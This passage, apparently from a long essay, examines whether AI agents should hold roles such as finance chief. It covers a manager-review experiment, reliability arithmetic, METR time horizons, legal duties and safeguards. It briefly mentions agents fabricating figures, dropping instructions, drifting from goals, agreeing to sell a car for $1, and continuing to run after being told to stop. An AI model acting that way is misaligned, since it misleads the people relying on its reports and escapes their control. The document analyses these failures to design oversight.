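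Only the stated author differed. One group of managers read that they had written the drafts with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's org chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

The researchers scored accuracy with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really are errors, with recall, the share of the errors that the manager flagged:

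$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages. If seven of those passages are errors, precision is 70%, recall is 35% and F1 is 0.47. If only six are errors, F1 falls to 0.40. A drop of about seven points on a 100-point scale can therefore mean that the manager found just one fewer of the 20 errors.

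The managers then decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Nearly all of them did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers also offered the choice with tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

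### No average effect, but a large one in some companies

Across the whole sample, the AI employee label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Accuracy averaged 48 out of 100 in the AI tool group and differed by less than half a point in the AI employee group. Given the margin of error, an average drop of more than about four points is unlikely.

The effect appeared among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. The figures in the last three columns are the AI tool group's averages plus the estimated effects.

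| Outcome in this subgroup | AI tool | AI employee | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 44 | 37 | −7 points | −16% |
| Errors caught (recall) | 37% | 30% | −7 points | −19% |
| Asked for further review, with tickets at stake | 50% | 72% | +22 points | +44% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | −9 points | −18% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | +8 points | +44% |

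The seven-point fall in accuracy and the 16% fall are the same result, because seven points is 16% of the starting score of 44. A relative change also depends on which outcome one counts. The share of errors that managers caught fell by 19%, but the share they missed rose by only 11%, from 63% to 70%.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice of an article that Wiles's co-authors wrote for Harvard Business Review, gives a third figure. It reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the author was an AI employee, but omits that this applies only to the subgroup. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure and also leaves out the limit. A reader of either notice would expect the "AI employee" label to affect managers everywhere, but the experiment did not find that.

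The 18% figure may come from recall, which fell by about 19% and fits the phrase "fewer errors" better than F1 does. The researchers' March 2026 draft, which they mark as preliminary, doesn't include the 18% figure. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a July version still gives 16%.

The managers missed most of the errors whether the agent was labeled a tool or an employee, which should concern an owner more than the label's effect. Suppose an agent puts one fabricated figure in five of every 100 reports, and managers catch fabrications at the same rate as the planted errors. A manager who thought of the agent as a tool would miss about 3.2 of the five fabrications, and one who thought of it as an employee would miss about 3.5. Halving the number of fabrications would prevent far more harm than changing the label.

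### How firm the subgroup result is

Researchers who find no overall effect can often find one in a subgroup if they test enough subgroups, so it matters whether they chose this one in advance. The study's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and requests for review among its outcomes but doesn't mention companies with agents on their charts. The full analysis plan, which may mention them, is not public.

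Wiles and colleagues asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels can't have influenced the answers. They also suggest that managers take the idea of an AI employee seriously only where their company does, which is a plausible reason to expect the result.

The published standard errors suggest that chance alone would produce so large a difference between the two kinds of company about 0.4% of the time for requests for review and 3% of the time for accuracy. For the shift in responsibility, the figure is 6% to 8%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also divided the managers by AI use, industry and company size, and found no similar pattern. With four divisions in all and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be about 19%. After a correction for this, the result on requests for review would still be statistically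 significant, but the result on accuracy would not.

The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the final sample worked at companies with agents on their charts, the subgroup contained about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label.

Of the managers with agents on their charts, 31% worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others, and more of them held lower management posts. They were also more likely to agree with nearly every statement about their company's attitude to AI, including that it presents AI as a tool, as a teammate and as a way to advance careers. They were twice as likely to report that it discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Large companies may send such mixed messages, or this group may include more people who tend to answer yes to survey questions.

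The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the companies had chosen whether to put agents on their charts. The experiment therefore can't show that taking an agent off the chart would make managers more careful.

The introductions managers read also differed in more than the label. The AI tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was introduced as having been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely, but familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup were, if anything, slightly more accurate with Alex's drafts than with the tool's.

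In an appendix, Wiles and colleagues make another comparison with the human employee. It uses the same regression with a different reference group, so its key estimates are identical to the main ones and add no new evidence.

### Responsibility that nobody can enforce

The researchers attribute their result to an "accountability wedge", a gap between whom people consider responsible and whom an organisation can hold responsible. A company can discipline, retrain or reassign a human employee who makes mistakes, but a bad performance review has no effect on an agent. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, describes a company where people ask why an agent called "Kevin" made a mistake. But the manager who approved Kevin's work is still answerable for it, and the law places duties on company officers regardless of what the org chart shows.

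Wiles told HRD that someone who named a spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve, rather than the person using the spreadsheet, had made an error. She also suggested that managers assume their company wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she speculates that managers can blame the technology team or the executives who wanted AI employees, whereas a manager of people usually expects to answer for a subordinate's mistakes. Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", because managers treat them neither like tools nor like human workers.

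If this explanation is right, managers who feel less responsible should check less carefully. The study's results by company size don't fit this prediction well. In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label shifted about six points of responsibility from the manager to the AI system, yet accuracy didn't fall.

The managers may also have had good reasons to check less. Those who already work with agents may have found them reliable, or may be used to a second person reviewing the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* describes a mathematical model in which workers who act rationally in their own interest can still check less than their employer needs.

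A careful check might take €50 of a manager's time, while a missed error might cost the manager €1,000 in lost bonus and the company €20,000. If the check always finds the error, it is worthwhile for the manager only when the chance of an error is above 5%, but for the company when it is above 0.25%. When a better agent reduces the error rate from 10% to 1%, the manager has a reason to stop checking, but the company still benefits from the check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly argues that companies may have to pay more to keep people checking as AI becomes more reliable.

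Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling some managers how often ALEX-3 had made mistakes. If that information removed the label's effect, expectations about quality would be a more likely cause than a lost sense of responsibility.

### Asking someone else to check

In an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests for review as people "passing the buck". Under the study's scoring, however, asking for help was the right choice for managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the AI employee label raised the share of this subgroup who chose correctly by about 17 points.

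Under the AI employee label, the company pays for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers than under the AI tool label, and a rough calculation suggests that it gets the same quality at best. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and the managers who ask for a review are as accurate as those who don't. Under the tool label, 63% of errors get past the first manager, and about 51% remain after the second reviews. Under the employee label, 70% get past the first manager, but about 51% remain in the end because more managers ask for a second review. If the second reviewer also thinks of the author as an AI employee and catches only 30%, about 55% remain.

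### Trust, job worries and adoption

Rogelberg also reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their company would use it. Wiles and colleagues' draft doesn't support attributing these differences to the label. About 21% of managers in the AI tool group were worried about their jobs, and the AI employee label changed that share by less than one percentage point.

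In the earlier survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate reported less trust and more worry about their jobs, but also more optimism. BCG's figure of 13% more uncertainty about professional identity also concerns how leaders talk about AI. These correlations can't show that the language caused the worry, because a company that is replacing staff with agents may also be more likely to call the agents teammates.

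The label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI tools either, although 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. It did raise the share who were comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to about 69%.

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and argues that this improves adoption. This only seems to contradict BCG's advice, because Fuller also keeps people responsible for oversight, and a company can follow all his recommendations without giving the agent a human name or a line manager. Kropp doesn't object to names or org charts, as long as companies manage their effects on staff.

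Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for important reviews, and making sure a second review doesn't replace a careful first one. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. A follow-up could give two groups the same ALEX-3 drafts and tell only one group that its members would personally answer for any errors.

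University at Buffalo (2025) describes a related experiment with more than 300 working adults, which varied how competent an AI seemed instead of its job title. People trusted the AI more and were more forgiving of small mistakes when it was presented as highly competent, but a major mistake destroyed their trust regardless. A manager who has caught a serious fabrication might therefore check more closely afterwards, whatever the agent's title. The managers in Wiles's experiment had no history with ALEX-3, so they could not have learned from its earlier mistakes.

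### From reviewing drafts to supervising an agent

The managers reviewed finished drafts, which had no consequences until somebody approved them. The American Association for Physician Leadership distinguishes between a tool that might give wrong information and an agent that might take a wrong action. Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent of the second kind, named Heath Ledger, that handles a company's invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order, recommends whether to pay and schedules routine payments. A human manager must approve the payments before any money leaves the company.

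A manager checking an agent's work would see a summary and supporting links that the agent had prepared. If the agent had invented a purchase order number or reported a bank balance without looking it up, the summary could still look consistent, and the manager would have to check the purchasing system or the bank account to discover the problem. Managers might catch fewer fabrications in an agent's reports than planted errors in a document. But real managers know their own companies, may have more than four minutes for each document, and have more to lose than a few tickets.

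The experiment also covered only one 20-minute session. Someone who supervises an AI finance chief reads its reports for months, and a long run of accurate ones may make careful checking seem pointless. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that researchers still need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Careful review can also come too late. If an agent has the authority to sign a loan agreement, a manager who reads every word of the monthly report will still learn about the loan after the company owes the money.

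## Whole roles or separate tasks

A review can come too late, so a company has to settle in advance what an agent may decide. It has roughly three options. It can appoint the agent as finance chief. It can keep a human finance chief who gives tasks to agents. Or it can eliminate the position and split the job into processes, such as the weekly cash check and the month-end close, with a named person responsible for each.

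The same model could do much of the same work under all three arrangements. They differ mainly in who notices work that nobody assigned. In the invented software company, the owner's two orders didn't mention payroll tax. An agent serving as finance chief would have to notice the omission by itself, while a human finance chief would almost certainly already know about the tax. A company run by processes would pay the tax only if it were on somebody's list.

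### Giving the agent the post

One reason to give a single agent the whole role is that it can see the payroll, the loan and the late-paying customer together. Companies also have long experience of managing people in such roles. *AI & Humans* (2026) argues that this experience carries over to agents, because they behave more like humans as their tasks require more cooperation.

In *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, published by the staff-management software company Workday, Scott recommends giving each agent a written job description with a title, a human manager and performance targets. The agent gets its own account, so the log doesn't attribute its actions, such as deleting a file, to an employee. At first it works in "shadow mode", drafting replies that nobody sends while someone compares them with what a human colleague wrote. For its first 30 days with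 real customers, a person approves every action, and later a manager checks a sample of them.

Scott contrasts two deployments. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, let an agent answer customers without forbidding it to change prices, and it agreed to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1. Morgan Stanley gave its agent a librarian's job, answering financial advisers' questions from more than 100,000 research reports, with no power to trade or move money. The bank's approach is better, but the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do. It would be just as safe if the bank called the agent a search tool. Answering questions from a set of reports is also much closer to a single task than to a finance chief's job.

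Calling an agent an employee may also weaken oversight. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers at companies that list agents on their organization charts checked an "AI employee" less carefully. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) cite this finding without mentioning that it was limited to those companies. They argue that firms should keep using such language but add clear standards, escalation rules and a human owner. Their example is the bank BNY, whose head of engineering says its digital employees are closely monitored and that "accountability always remains with our people".

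The comparison with a new employee is weakest on learning, because a probation period can reveal what an agent does badly but won't teach it much. Scott writes that an employee who edits an agent's draft is training it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use that method to adjust a model, but editing an email doesn't change the model. The agent is likely to repeat the mistake unless someone collects the edits for training or the harness saves them in the agent's notes.

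### Keeping a human in the post

In *AI agents shouldn't have a job title*, the makers of RunLLM, an agent that helps engineers deal with software outages, argue against selling agents as whole roles. They think a person knows one job in depth, including its odd cases, while an agent can do the learnable parts of several neighbouring jobs. They describe agents sold as sales representatives, which are good at finding the right company and person to contact but write generic messages that win few customers. A buyer who expected a salesperson is disappointed, but might have been satisfied if the agent had handed its research to a person who could write.

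HurumoAI's fundraising fits this account well, since Kyle was good at finding investors and bad at meeting them.

RunLLM's makers also point to coding tools, which they say won trust because companies such as Cursor promised help with writing code rather than an engineer. George Sivulka, the founder of Hebbia, which sells AI to large companies, attributes that success to the fact that code either runs or doesn't, so the work can be tested by running it. Both explanations may be partly right, but Sivulka's is more useful to someone dividing up a finance chief's job. Matching a bank statement to the ledger has a similarly clear test, but deciding when to raise money doesn't, whatever the product is called. RunLLM's makers admit that they use a job title for their own product because customers search for it, even though they think it describes the product poorly.

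Keeping a human finance chief means paying a salary, and that person may approve the agents' work without reading it properly. The managers in the experiment missed most of the planted errors. But a finance chief has other ways to discover a false balance, such as a call from the bank or a conversation with the customer who supposedly paid. Under this arrangement, a founder without employees has to find time to be the finance chief.

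### Replacing the post with processes

Sivulka blames agents' failures mostly on the people instructing them, according to *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He believes almost nobody can describe a task clearly enough, and estimates that one employee in 100 can. When a description is unclear, agents call themselves repeatedly to make up for the missing information.

The remedy in Hebbia's *You just hired a million bad employees* is to turn vague human processes into code and write "evals", tests that define a good result. For the invented company, this would mean writing down what a correct month-end close looks like and testing every close against it. The company might then need only someone responsible for the test instead of a finance chief for that part of the job.

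Several earlier results support him. Telling the simulated fund manager that profit was its "one and only goal" removed most of its drift, and Claudius improved when Anthropic made it follow procedures. In Princeton's CEO-Bench, a fixed rule beat every model.

Clear instructions weren't always enough, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule in YC-Bench, and Luna didn't apply the lateness policy it had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in CEO-Bench varied widely under the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the variation. Sivulka offers no data for his one-in-100 estimate, and his company benefits if customers decide they need help describing their work.

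A company can also divide the job into processes and keep the title. A reader's comment on the essay by RunLLM's makers describes an agent named Nate who "owns sales". Ordinary code runs Nate's work as a fixed sequence of small steps, some done by models and some by people. Other programs prompt stalled models and clean up half-finished work. The commenter finds the personality useful but credits the sequence of steps with making the agent reliable.

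Work can be missed when no process covers it. The people responsible for the cash check and the close might each assume that the other is watching the customer who brings in half the revenue. Somebody has to be responsible for whatever the processes leave out, and that is a large part of a finance chief's job.

### The arithmetic of a long tenure

An agent that holds a post for years needs to be far more reliable than its monthly record might suggest. EnterpriseArena runs for 132 months. If an agent gets through each month without a serious failure 99% of the time, and the months are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is

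$$0.99^{132} \approx 0.27$$

or about 27%. For a 90% chance over the whole period, the monthly rate would have to be

$$0.9^{1/132} \approx 0.9992$$

or about 99.92%. That allows one bad month in roughly 1,250, which is about one a century.

Dividing the work into separate tasks doesn't by itself reduce the number of failures. At a 99% monthly success rate, the company should expect about 1.3 bad months in 11 years under any of the three arrangements. Dividing the work helps when the company checks a task's result before anybody relies on it, because it can then have the work redone.

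Real failures are not independent, and this can make the outlook better or worse. Suppose an agent never fails at nine companies in ten but has a 10% chance of failing each month at the tenth. Its average failure rate in the first month is still 1%, but 90% of the companies get through all 132 months. Agents do fail unevenly in this way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the non-profit testing organisation METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

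If a company is one that the agent handles badly, its owner has only a 10% chance of finding out in a one-month trial, compared with 72% in a one-year trial. Scott's 30 days of full approval therefore look short for a finance chief, since they would include only one month-end close.

Failures can also build up unseen. The agents in EnterpriseArena survived about 17% of their runs, and most of the bankruptcies came between months 40 and 60, because the starting cash had kept the agents solvent until the economy worsened. A steady monthly survival rate of about 98.7% would have produced the same overall survival, but with fewer than a fifth of the bankruptcies in those months. An owner who judged the agents by their first two years would have seen almost no failures.

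Detection and repair change the calculation. If someone catches a share *d* of the failures and repairs them before they do harm, the 27% becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.01(1-d)\right)^{132}$$

One group of managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught 37% of the planted errors. If a reviewer caught serious failures at that rate, the agent's chance of lasting 11 years without harm would rise to about 43%. Raising that chance to 90% would require catching about 92% of failures. Six reviewers could do that if they missed errors independently of one another, but they would probably miss many of the same ones.

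A delay before the harm also helps. If a failure does no harm for three months, such as an over-optimistic forecast at a company with plenty of cash, a monthly reviewer has three chances to find it. If those reviews were independent, the chance of lasting 11 years without harm would be about 72%. Once a loan agreement is signed, a later review is too late, so the reviewer has to check it before the signature.

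### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of progress in AI agents. They measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can hold a job. METR has skilled people complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than the person.

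In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond that length. At 80% success, the horizon falls to just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. The drop was proportionally larger for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, gives it about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. The margins of error are wide, and the range for the 12-hour estimate is 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

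A finance chief that failed one month in five would be useless, so the horizon at 99% would be more relevant. METR doesn't publish one, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The usual form of the curve gives a rough idea of how far the figure might fall:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

*t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 give a *b* of about 0.6, which implies a 99% success rate on tasks of about 20 seconds. The same calculation for Mythos Preview, using 16 hours and three hours, gives a task length of about four minutes.

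Both results are calculated, not measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, contrary to the usual assumption, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The curve is therefore doubtful for short tasks, where this calculation depends on it most. Still, a 16-hour horizon does not imply 99% reliability on a day's work.

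METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could take over every job. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and agents did worse on messier tasks. The human completion times are also closer to those of a new recruit or outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the company.

A long job is also different from a long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Closing the books every month for 11 years is partly like that, although each month starts from the previous month's balances. In METR's tests, somebody always gives the agent the task, whereas GPT-5.4 failed as a simulated finance chief largely because it stopped looking for work that needed doing.

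In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

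Figures from real work vary just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs trained models.

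In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and judge success differently. The gap between kinds of work is more useful to an owner deciding what to delegate. Given the improvement since March, any list of suitable tasks will need regular revision.

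### What the law reserves for people

In the United States, a company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission can't let an AI agent sign for its finance chief. Section 302 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, which they must have evaluated in the 90 days before the report.

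The SEC rule *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* (eCFR) requires each officer to sign and bars anyone else from signing for them under a power of attorney. A parallel rule for other reporting companies contains the same ban (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). An agent can therefore draft the report, but the officer must be able to vouch for its contents.

Giving an agent the title probably wouldn't avoid the duty, because section 302 also covers "persons performing similar functions". Another section of the Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay certain bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts, but an agent has no bonus to repay. Most small private companies don't file these reports, so a start-up like HurumoAI has more freedom.

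Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be "a natural person", which rules out an agent. The section on officers doesn't contain those words and leaves titles and duties to the company's bylaws or a board resolution. That omission doesn't establish that an agent can legally be an officer, because the legislators may never have considered the possibility.

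Delaware law puts a company's business under the board's direction, so directors would still be in charge of a company with an "AI chief executive". The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. It is unclear how far this protection covers reports written by an agent, so a director who relied on a bank balance the agent had invented might have less protection than one misled by a human finance chief.

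A company is also likely to be responsible for what its agent tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of buying their ticket. The airline's policy page ruled this out, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

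In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. The ruling also depended on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence, but it would have to defend its own conduct and couldn't blame the agent.

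### Safeguards for each failure

The most dependable safeguards work even when the model's output is wrong. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from tests designed for other purposes.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A source record for each reported figure or piece of work | Accounting tests have used it to find errors |
| Dropped instruction | Approval limits outside the model | In use at Anthropic's shop; Scott proposes them without test results |
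| Drift | Regular restatement of the whole goal | Experiments tested clearer and more complete prompts, but not a regular schedule |
| Stoppage | An alarm for missing activity | Proposed here from simulation logs; one user describes a similar device |
| Runaway activity | A stop that doesn't depend on the agent | In use at HurumoAI and in CAMEL |

A source record has to come from outside the agent, because the agent's own notes may contain an earlier fabrication. When the hypothetical finance agent reports a balance, the harness can attach the bank's reply, and if there isn't one, the harness shouldn't send the report. FinBalance's check on reported totals worked in a similar way. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it found nothing. Scott suggests telling it to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues' experiment supports this.

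Approval limits enforce an order even when the model has lost or disregarded it. If the bank won't release a loan without the owner's signature, the ban on borrowing holds even when a compaction deletes it from the agent's history. Scott writes that letting a customer service agent authorise only refunds under $50 caps the damage, but the agent also needs a daily limit, because a thousand refunds of $49 cost $49,000. The approver should be a person or a fixed rule, since Seymour Cash approved many concessions and human approval stopped the sale of the $5 MacBooks.

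Restating the goal takes little effort, and indirect evidence suggests it helps. Models did better when Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of an instruction into one message. But an inherited history still drew several of Menon and colleagues' trading agents away from their goal, even when the goal was stated emphatically. An owner should therefore restate the goal to an agent with a fresh history and compare the company's actual position with that goal. This comparison would have revealed the mistake of the agents that bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones.

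An activity alarm has to monitor the company as well as the agent's messages, because GPT-5.4 sent a calm explanation every month. In its published run, cash fell from $34.4 million in month 27 to $1.9 million in month 34, or about $4.6 million a month. New money could take six months to arrive, so a sensible alarm would have gone off when cash fell below about $28 million, around month 29 and about five months before the low point. The company recovered for a while, then ran out of money in month 59. The $28 million threshold relies on hindsight, but even an alarm for any month without a balance check would have gone off at least 15 times by month 27. An owner might have learned to ignore that many alarms while cash was plentiful, so a cash threshold seems the better trigger.

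Spending alerts are already common, but they address a different problem. One company told analysts at the bank UBS that its monthly bill from Anthropic had grown from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July. According to Lichtenberg, the company now sends alerts when spending passes a monthly threshold and plans to restrict which staff can use the most expensive models, but he reports no results. Such an alert could detect two agents messaging each other all night, though perhaps late, but never an idle AI finance chief, because an idle agent costs almost nothing to run.

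A runaway agent needs a stop mechanism in its harness or in the systems it uses. At HurumoAI, telling the agents to stop didn't work reliably, but Bohacek's script did. Scott's proposal for temporary access could serve the same purpose. The agent has no permissions by default and gets a temporary pass for each job, so its owner can stop it by issuing no more passes.

Stopping an executive agent leaves its job undone. If the owner cuts off the finance agent the day before payday, somebody else needs the bank login, the list of salaries and the authority to pay them. Luna's shop had no such backup during the June outage, when the employee on duty couldn't take payment.
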